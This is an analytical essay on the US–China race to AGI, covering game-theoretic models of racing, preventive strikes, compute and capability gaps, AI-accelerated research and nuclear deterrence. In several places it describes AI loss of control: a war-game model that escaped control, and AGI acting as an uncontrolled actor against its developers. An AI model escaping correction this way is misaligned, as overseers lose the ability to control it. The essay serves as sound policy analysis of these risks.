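# The race between states to reach AGI first, and the incentive to strike before a rival does

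## The race to AGI and the game theory needed to analyse it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant cognitive work at human level or better. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and many strategists expect the state that gets it first to gain far more than the state that gets it second. That difference is the first-mover advantage. If it is large, it bears on what governments do long before anyone has AGI. A government that expects to lose the race has a reason to hurry and, if hurrying will not be enough, a reason to stop the other side. The argument has five steps:

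1. The first state to reach AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals if it chose to.
2. Each state believes this, and cannot trust the others to hold back.
3. Speed raises the chance of being first, and a state can buy some of that speed by giving up safety.
4. Sabotage (covert or deniable action, by cyber or physical means) or open attack can stop a rival in time.
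5. So each state races, and each is tempted to strike a rival that looks likely to win.

The conclusion that states have a reason to race requires much weaker assumptions than the conclusion that they have a reason to strike. A state has a reason to reach AGI first even if it expects only a decade of richer industries and better weapons. A government will be tempted to strike only if it expects a loss so large and lasting that it would risk war to avoid it, and has a means of attack that would work. One can therefore consistently accept the first half of step 5 and reject the second.

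The danger also depends on what governments believe, so it could be real even if step 1 is false. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could ever give a state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that even if such a strike is technically impossible, a government could still attack because it fears that a rival is close to achieving it.

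Step 3 endangers everyone, including the winner of the race, because a system built in a hurry is more likely to end in loss of control. In that outcome, an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and cannot be stopped or corrected. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, argues that AI companies already cut corners on safety and security because of commercial competition, and that the consequences will grow as the technology advances.

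TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in Paris that followed the steps almost exactly. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played the American and Chinese sides. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Neither team spent anything on safety research in the turn that brought human-level AI within reach. One team eventually deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped control. The game is weak evidence, because its designers wrote into the rules their own view that powerful AI is near and probably dangerous. But it does show how readily informed people reach this outcome once they accept the premises.

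### Where the argument came from

Most of the reasoning about a race to AGI is older than modern AI. During the Cold War, Thomas Schelling, Glenn Snyder and others worked out how two powers could be caught in an arms race that left both worse off but that neither could stop alone. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied similar reasoning to machines. In a passage quoted by TIME, he wrote that a law against superhuman AIs "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

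The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the first step "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the argument to make the case for an American sprint to AGI. Think tanks took up the argument from 2025. A prominent one was RAND, the research organisation that did much of the original Cold War work. Its report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race formally and explicitly places itself in the tradition of Schelling and Snyder.

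### Payoffs, dominant strategies and equilibrium

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. A payoff is a number that stands for how much a player values an outcome. The game that matters most here also comes from RAND, where the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950. They had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play it a hundred times for small change. Each man chose between two moves without knowing the other's choice. With modern labels for the moves, the payoffs in cents were as follows, Alchian's first and Williams's second:

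| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

If Williams cooperates, Alchian gets 1 cent by defecting and only half a cent by cooperating. If Williams defects, Alchian gets nothing by defecting but loses a cent by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, one that is best for a player whatever the other does. It is also dominant for Williams, who gets 2 cents instead of 1 by defecting if Alchian cooperates, and half a cent instead of a loss if Alchian defects.

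Two players who follow this reasoning end in the bottom right corner, where Alchian gets nothing and Williams gets half a cent. That corner is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Alchian would fall from 0 to −1 by switching, and Williams from ½ to −1. Both would do better in the top left corner, but it is not an equilibrium, because each player can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. Later in 1950 the mathematician Albert Tucker illustrated a game of this kind with a story about two prisoners, which gave the "prisoner's dilemma" its name.

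Alchian and Williams did not behave as the theory predicted. They both cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds and both defected in only 14. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game, in which a player can punish a defection later. His objection matters for AGI because the loser of the race would have no later round in which to punish anything if the winner could dominate everyone afterwards. The loser might still be able to punish a defection if the race is a long series of smaller steps.

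If the table represents the AGI race, "cooperate" means developing AGI at a careful pace and "defect" means racing. Abraham and colleagues describe the resulting trap for the United States and China, in which neither can change its strategy alone without losing out, though both would benefit if they changed together. But the trap depends on the order of the payoffs, which nobody has measured. A government that feared loss of control enough might prefer mutual restraint even to racing against a rival that holds back. The game would then be a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and to race otherwise. The two games call for different policies, so much of the dispute about the AGI race is about which payoffs belong in the table.

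### The security dilemma and the two kinds of first attack

The race can start even if neither state wants domination. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic explanation in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. For example, a country builds missiles because it fears invasion. Its neighbour sees them and builds its own, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

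Jervis held that the dilemma is more severe when attacking is easier than defending, and when an observer cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. With AI, these preparations are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observe that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. A data centre that trains a model for drug discovery looks from outside like one that trains a model for cyber attack, and it may well do both. Whether AGI would make attacking easier than defending is not yet settled, since that depends on how it would help each side in each domain.

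Strategists distinguish two kinds of attack motivated by fear. A state launches a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq was not about to strike and any Iraqi bomb was years away. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack.

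A government needs evidence of an imminent attack to justify pre-emption, and may have only hours to decide, whereas it can justify prevention with a forecast. A state could bomb a rival's data centres because it expects the rival to have AGI in a year, even if the rival has shown no sign of hostile intent. Most of the attacks that writers on AGI worry about are preventive. But the two kinds can become harder to distinguish as the rival gets closer to AGI. Brundage warns that a state which thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Such a state fears both a change in the balance of power and an attack.

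### The contest in late 2026

Only the United States and China are near the front. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also spending heavily. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to a 2026 report by the German broadcaster DW, China was once as much as five years behind and now lags by a few months.

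Several groups have estimated how many months Chinese models trail American ones. The research group Epoch AI, which scores models on an index combining many benchmarks, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Its data stop in December 2025. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. A Mozilla report puts the gap at four months for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. DeepSeek's own researchers estimated in October 2026 that they were roughly three to six months behind, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI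 model rollouts* (2026).

A lag of three to eight months is a fair reading of this evidence, but the size of the gap depends greatly on how it is measured. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the American lead as around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Stanford's AI Index, which Futurism reported on, put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, using ratings of the quality of models' answers. Such small percentages are compatible with a lag of many months, as Epoch AI's scores show. In November 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's index and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, a difference of about 6 per cent. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147 in April, so the same difference amounts to nearly seven months. Because the index has no natural zero, a percentage difference between scores means very little.

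The lag also differs by ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. Cyber ability matters more than average ability in a contest where early AI systems might serve as weapons. Published estimates compare models that companies have released or are about to release, but a state that wanted to know whether it was losing would care about the models its rival keeps inside the laboratory.

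The gap in computing power is far wider than the gap in model scores. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25 per cent, the equivalent of some 5 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. That implies the equivalent of a little over 1 million H100s for all Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of the same year.

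The ownership figure leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would raise China's holdings by more than half. The same page reports, based on customs records, that since 2022 about 10 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. By either measure, the United States has at least seven times as much as China.

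China's own chip production will not close that gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

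The gap between American and Chinese AI is much larger in chips than in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models within the year, and argued that total computing power would still decide who gained most from AI. China did match them, but only briefly and on some rankings. The argument about chips has held up better. A state with AGI and seven times its rival's chips could put roughly seven times as many copies to work on research or anything else. Comparisons between single models don't measure this advantage.

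Another part of the answer is that Chinese developers have drawn on American resources. One method is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, which American companies have begun to block. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also requires licences when Chinese companies use large clusters of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Z.AI's next flagship model was late partly because of the blocks on distillation, and that Moonshot's interval between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing. DeepSeek's researchers thought that a complete end to distillation could lengthen their own lag to nine months.

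### States as players, companies as builders

The two-by-two table has two players, who each make one choice. To model the race this way, Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that countries guide the choices of firms, and that a country can always go faster by moving resources away from reducing risk. Neither government runs its AI industry quite that way. Five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from companies like these.

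Treating each country as a single player leaves out the competition between companies within it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other for customers and researchers, and would continue to do so even if China dropped out of the race. An American government that wanted to choose "cooperate" would therefore have to restrain several firms at once, and most of the laws it would need do not exist yet. The speed of AI development is also a poor guide to a government's intentions. Beijing may see American companies moving quickly and infer a national strategy, when the companies are largely competing for market share.

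Governments may also want something other than the prize the model assumes. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee that China's policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services, not to reach AGI. A former White House adviser told TIME that many in the Trump administration thought talk of an intelligence explosion was overblown. Even if AGI is not its goal, the administration is plainly racing, since it has called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

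Treating each state as a single decision-maker weakens some steps of the argument more than others. It does a good deal of damage to steps 2 and 3, on trust and on safety, because the people who decide how fast to go and how carefully to test work mostly in companies. It does much less to step 4, because states are responsible for export controls, bombing raids and most acts of serious sabotage, so a single decision-maker is a reasonable approximation for those actions.

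The model also treats the two players as separate, though China's progress depends partly on America's. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into homegrown and US-derived, the latter including those gained through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. It argues that what matters for policy is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. To the extent that Chinese progress is US-derived, an American sprint also speeds up China, and an American slowdown would shrink the lead less than a count of months suggests.

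## Whether the first state to reach AGI could dominate the others

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This is a very demanding standard, and even a very large first-mover advantage can fall short of it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, a far longer lead than anyone has in AI today. Historians can argue about whether it could have defeated the Soviet Union in that time, but it had fewer than a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and never came close to dictating Soviet policy.

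The value of an advantage depends on the losses a state would suffer in using it and on how long it lasts, as well as on the chance of success. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of arguments about artificial superintelligence (ASI), separates a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to get its way against any adversary but may suffer heavy losses, while an overwhelming advantage also makes those losses negligible. If the loser of a war could still launch a few nuclear missiles, the winner might be certain of both victory and the loss of several cities, and few governments would use an advantage like that. A lead that lasts six months is also of little use to a state that needs two years to build anything with it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*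 (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the all-out race to an expectation that the first mover's advantage will be both overwhelming and enduring.

How would AGI produce such a lead? Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists four capabilities that people have claimed for it:

- military and cyber power that other states could not defend against;
- defences that would protect its owner even from a large nuclear attack;
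- economic growth fast enough to transform the distribution of power;
- control of information good enough to "manipulate and reprogram adversary political systems".

AI could also speed up AI research and so turn a small lead into a large one, and this possibility supports all four.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list five national security problems that AGI might create, which Mitre presented to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). AGI might suddenly produce "wonder weapons" that give the first mover a decisive edge. It might also shift the balance of power more gradually, help nonexperts build weapons of mass destruction, or become an independent actor that nobody controls, and the pursuit of it might make the world less stable. Only wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power would let one state dominate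 others. Weapons built by nonexperts and uncontrolled AI systems would threaten the winner of the race as much as the loser.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

A state that is a few months ahead has better AI than its rivals, and how much better depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The best public models now reach about 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If two countries move along the same curve and one is L months ahead, its models can do tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long. METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months, so the same lead used to be worth much less:

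| Lead | Ratio of task lengths if they double every 7 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |

Epoch AI found that China lags by seven months on average. A lag of that length used to mean a factor of two in what models can do and now means nearly four, so China could stay seven months behind while the gap in capability widens. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already reported that growth had sped up from roughly threefold per year before 2024 to tenfold. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. METR's figure from November 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

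The table assumes that both countries improve at the same pace. Most arguments for a decisive advantage assume instead that the leader improves faster, because its AI takes over the work of improving AI. According to Delaney, once one group has automated AI research, each better system speeds up the development of the next, so a small lead can grow rapidly.

AI already appears to be speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether this was happening at Anthropic (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the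 next year.

If progress speeds up once a country's AI reaches a certain level, the leader's advantage in capability can grow even though its lead in time stays the same. Suppose two countries are seven months apart, the length of tasks their AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, and each country's pace doubles when its AI reaches that level. In the seven months before the follower gets there, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 14 months at the old pace. Its models can then do tasks about 15 times as long as the follower's, up from 3.8 times. The ratio stays at 15 after that because both countries are moving at the doubled pace.

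The answer depends heavily on the size of the boost, and nobody knows that size well. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave METR speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. In the example above, a speed-up of 1.1 produces a ratio of 4.4, a speed-up of 1.4 produces 6.6, and one of 2.9 produces about 50. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. One thing in the finding's favour is that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

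If every gain in capability raises the leader's pace again, rather than just once, the gap keeps widening for as long as the leader keeps finding improvements. This is called an intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought that its duration would largely determine whether one project ended up alone at the front. If it took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before a second one began, but if it took years, several projects would probably go through it at about the same time.

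### Why task length is not a measure of power

A state whose AI can do tasks ten times as long as its rival's is not ten times as powerful. The gap in ability behind a tenfold lead also depends on how long the tasks are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

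Military value also tends to depend on crossing a threshold. An attacker gains a great deal from a system that can find a way into a particular command network, but nothing for that purpose from one that narrowly fails. A lead of 1.8 could therefore decide one contest while a lead of 10 made no difference to another.

The tasks are a narrow sample. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows it well. METR expects task lengths across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

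Models do worse where the work calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning a war or running an alliance looks more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

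*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. Correcting a constant error of that size would not change the ratio between two countries, because both countries' figures would shrink by the same factor. But the paper also finds that OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If real work improves more slowly than benchmark scores, every lead in the table gives a smaller advantage than it appears to.

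The doubling time is fairly robust on METR's own tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Some changes moved the estimated length of tasks that models can complete by more than a factor of two, but none moved the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. With an error of 10 per cent, a 12-month lead would still multiply that length by between about 8 and 13. The claim that a short lead now means a large difference in software ability is therefore well supported, but it is doubtful what a state could do with that advantage.

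### Cyber attack, growth and control of information

Mitre asked the senators what their government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of humans. A state with such a model might find so many security flaws in an enemy's networks that it could launch what Mitre calls a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy completely unable to retaliate with cyberattacks. This is probably the quickest route to dominance, because software doesn't have to be built in factories. But the victim would still have its army and its nuclear weapons, and it could start repairing its networks.

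A cyber strike would therefore be most valuable as the opening of a conventional war. Fearon accepts that a state would fight far better, at least for a while, if it could remove every intruder from its own systems and disable the enemy's command networks. He doesn't know whether that is realistic, or whether a state could acquire the ability without its rival noticing. He expects that if both sides had it, the effect would be mildly calming, because no commander could be sure that such a complicated operation would work.

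Fearon guesses that AGI would help defenders more than attackers in land warfare, because it would improve surveillance and targeting, and attackers have to cross open ground. He still thinks the first state to use it well could seize limited territory, much as Azerbaijan used drones to help it take Nagorno-Karabakh. Taiwan is the most important case. Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the western Pacific, and better targeting could help China disable those forces at the start of an invasion. A Chinese takeover of Taiwan would be a huge event, but it would fall far short of world domination.

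Economic growth is a slower route to dominance but arguably a stronger one. OpenAI, in a document on international security, notes that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than specific weapons have. If two economies start level, and one grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the first will be ten times as large after a decade. Before 1945, an advantage that large would have decided almost any war between great powers. No large economy has ever grown by 30 per cent a year, but an economy in which machines do most of the work, including the research, would have no close precedent.

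Control of information is the least convincing of the routes. Its advocates imagine AI persuasive enough to make a rival's population or leaders serve its owner's purposes. Fearon agrees that a rival could do little against such AI, but he considers it fanciful. He expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and less trusting, roughly as social media already has. A state could weaken a rival that way, but controlling it is much harder, particularly when the rival can block foreign platforms, as China does.

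### Fearon's argument from nuclear deterrence

If the loser of the race has nuclear weapons, its rival's larger economy and better army may not be enough. Fearon's argument runs as follows:

1. A state that can destroy an attacker's cities is reasonably safe from invasion, however weak its army and economy.
2. AGI could take that safety away only by making possible a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence.
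3. Nobody could be confident that a disarming strike would work against a well-prepared arsenal.
4. No defence could stop every means of delivering a bomb.
5. So even a much richer state with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, or force it to give up anything vital.

Schelling observed that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea shows how much protection this gives. Its economy is tiny, and it has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. Yet no one invades it, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, has not been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting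 a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win.

The first argument against a disarming strike is its complexity, since the attacker has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons, all at nearly the same moment. If it attacks 500 warheads and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, five will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is less than 1 per cent. To have even odds of destroying all of them, it would need a success rate of about 99.86 per cent on each.

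The attacker also cannot find out its true success rate, because it can test a missile or a sensor but cannot rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy. AGI could run better simulations, but these would still depend on unchecked assumptions. This uncertainty is important to the argument because it may lead a leader to refuse to order even a strike that would have succeeded.

The defender can add to the uncertainty for very little money. A general who chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private makes a choice no AI can predict, because the information does not exist until the coin lands. The defender can choose routes for submarines and mobile launchers the same way. It can also keep its nuclear systems physically separate from outside networks (air-gapping) and use printed tables of random codes for the messages it has to send by radio.

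Air gaps matter because the calculation about 500 warheads assumes that each one survives or fails independently. One hidden flaw in a command network could disable every launcher at once, which makes cyber attack the most plausible way around the argument. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary. Before the defender recovered, the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government, and would still have the original problem of finding all the weapons. Delaney considers using tiny drones to set off small explosions that block the missiles' launch mechanisms, and concludes that this would probably leave dozens of warheads usable.

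Edward Geist of RAND goes further than Fearon in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that no computer, however intelligent its software, could do the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike. Sensor fusion combines readings from radars, satellites and other sensors into one picture of where the targets are, which requires working out which readings belong to the same object. If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair up the readings, and with 20 objects there are more than two billion billion. Good algorithms can handle two sensors without trying every pairing. With three or more, the general problem is NP-hard, which computer scientists treat as a sign that exact solutions become impractical as the problem grows. Geist also argues that the defender can make the problem as hard as it likes by adding decoys.

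Geist's conclusion is somewhat too strong if it rests on computational complexity alone. A problem can be intractable in the worst case but manageable in most real cases, and armed forces already track aircraft with methods that give approximate answers. But approximate answers are not good enough for a disarming strike, since an attacker that gets the locations of five out of 500 launchers wrong may lose five cities. Geist's and Fearon's arguments are more persuasive together than either is alone, because the attacker must locate the launchers almost perfectly while the defender can keep making that harder.

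A perfect defence would be harder still. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and each decoy is one more object the defence must distinguish from a real warhead. A state could also attack without missiles, by smuggling small bombs into the rival's cities along drug trafficking routes, releasing underwater drones near ports, or placing weapons on the seabed. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defence. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships cannot follow.

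Any claim that a nuclear state could resist a rival with AGI can be answered by imagining a more capable AGI, perhaps one that could detect every smuggled bomb. Fearon offers no argument against that example, and he admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers in charge of the missiles. But he argues that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only sensible policy is to stop everyone from building it, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. People who argue for winning the race need AGI to be powerful enough to defeat a nuclear state but still safe in the hands of its owner.

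*AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Washington think tank CSIS, applies similar reasoning to American policy. It argues that a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it were large enough to threaten the American homeland, which nuclear deterrence makes unlikely. But the essay assumes that deterrence will hold, so its argument works only if Fearon and Geist are right about the technology.

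### Replies to the nuclear argument

Fearon mainly shows that AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear power, but a country can lose a great deal without being conquered. Delaney counts China as near-totally disempowered if the Communist Party falls or if China stops being a great power, and the second could happen without an invasion. North Korea, for example, is safe from invasion, but no Chinese or American government would be content with North Korea's position in the world.

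The leader could also coerce its rival in small steps, such as disrupting its satellites, taking over its export markets, sabotaging its AI projects and detaching its allies one at a time. A nuclear threat is much less credible over a damaged data centre than when a state's survival is at stake. Fearon thinks the target could always respond by raising the risk of nuclear war, but he limits this claim to "sufficiently important matters". The best reply to him seems to be that the target could suffer a long series of losses, none of which is important enough on its own. This suggests that the first state to reach AGI could gain far more than an ordinary first-mover advantage while its rival's deterrent remained intact.

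Very fast growth could weaken the argument, which assumes a well-prepared arsenal. An arsenal that is well prepared against today's weapons may not be against those of an economy ten times larger. North Korea's example is somewhat reassuring, because it has kept its deterrent against an opponent whose economy is many times larger than its own. But that opponent's technology has improved at a pace that a poor country can roughly follow. If AGI compressed decades of military research into a year or two, the defender might not have time to build new submarines or hide its launchers. Fearon acknowledges that the speed of countermeasures matters in a conventional war, and that their speed in the nuclear case would depend on politics and organisation.

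But the reply succeeds only if the leader can build a very large number of sensors and weapons before its rival reacts. The rival would probably see the factories going up, and it could respond with measures that need no advanced technology, such as dispersing its warheads, adding decoys and changing its launch procedures. The leader could gain a decisive advantage this way, but the physical economy would have to grow almost as fast as the software improves, and no evidence yet suggests that it would.

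If AGI weakened a state's deterrent, that state would try to restore it by building more warheads and new delivery systems. It might programme its missiles to need no contact after launch, which would protect them from hacking but also prevent anyone from calling them off. It might hide bombs in its rival's cities. Fearon acknowledges that such an arms race would be costly and dangerous. AGI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it didn't let any state dominate the others, especially since the mere belief that one state will soon gain an advantage can be enough to cause an attack.

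### What wears a lead away

In practice, the follower can take some of its progress from the leader, and distilling the leader's models is the cheapest way to do so. DeepSeek's researchers estimated a lag of three to six months. At the current pace at which METR finds task lengths growing, the leader's models can therefore do tasks 1.8 to 3.2 times as long as the follower's. The researchers thought the lag could be nine months without distillation, which would raise the ratio to 5.7. Distillation is worth a lot to China, although American companies would keep a substantial lead even with it.

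Distillation also stops working if the leader keeps its best model to itself, because rivals then have no answers to copy. But a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use earns no revenue and does nothing for the wider economy, so a state that hides its AI to preserve its lead gives up part of the growth that was supposed to make the lead decisive.

Espionage could erase the lead in models. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in files that a thief can copy, so a state that stole them would have the finished system without paying for the research. Delaney notes that if the follower can still steal weights deep into an intelligence explosion, a large lead in capability may never appear. But the thief would still need chips to run the model, and China has so many fewer than the United States that it would probably start to fall behind again until the next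 theft.

China may even prefer to come second. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and rely on China's ability to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Such a government would invest heavily in spying and see little reason to attack American laboratories whose research it hoped to use.

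Inventing a technology first has often mattered less than adopting it well. Britain's navy built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies used them to much greater effect in the Second World War. Mitre draws the same lesson from the wider history of military innovation. A state can't use even a brilliant design for a drone swarm until it has built factories, trained crews and settled thousands of small disputes about who does what. Fearon thinks AGI would be of limited help with these disputes, which come from conflicting interests rather than a lack of intelligence. Mueller assumes that integrating AGI into major economies and armed forces will take more than a few years.

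AI research is an exception. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research within days, without a procurement process or a factory. The leader's advantage in AI may therefore grow quickly while its army has gained almost nothing from it. If the army needs three years to put AGI to effective use and the rival is seven months behind, the rival will have its own AGI for the last 29 months of that period. The rival's system may be much weaker than the leader's, especially if the leader's research has sped up, but the rival can still use it to find flaws in its own networks, design decoys and plan how to hide its launchers. Fearon's argument is meant to hold even for a defender with no AGI, and a close follower would be better protected.

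## When the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a trust dilemma

A state that is sure its rival will hold back would still prefer to race in a prisoner's dilemma, but would prefer to hold back too in a trust dilemma. In both games, the two states do worse if both race than if both hold back, so an argument that racing is bad for everyone doesn't settle which game the United States and China are in.

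### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues make that comparison with four quantities. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives up some safety. The country that builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance of being first is x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers everything a rushed AGI might do to them, including loss of control, new weapons in the hands of amateurs, and war between the powers.

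A country's expected payoff is its chance of being first times A, plus its chance of being second times B, minus c if anyone hurried:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Country is cautious** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country hurries** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Subtracting the top row from the bottom row gives the gain from hurrying. Against a cautious rival, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. Hurrying raises the chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, and c is the loss from the danger that hurrying creates. Against a rival that hurries, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), because the country incurs c whatever it does.

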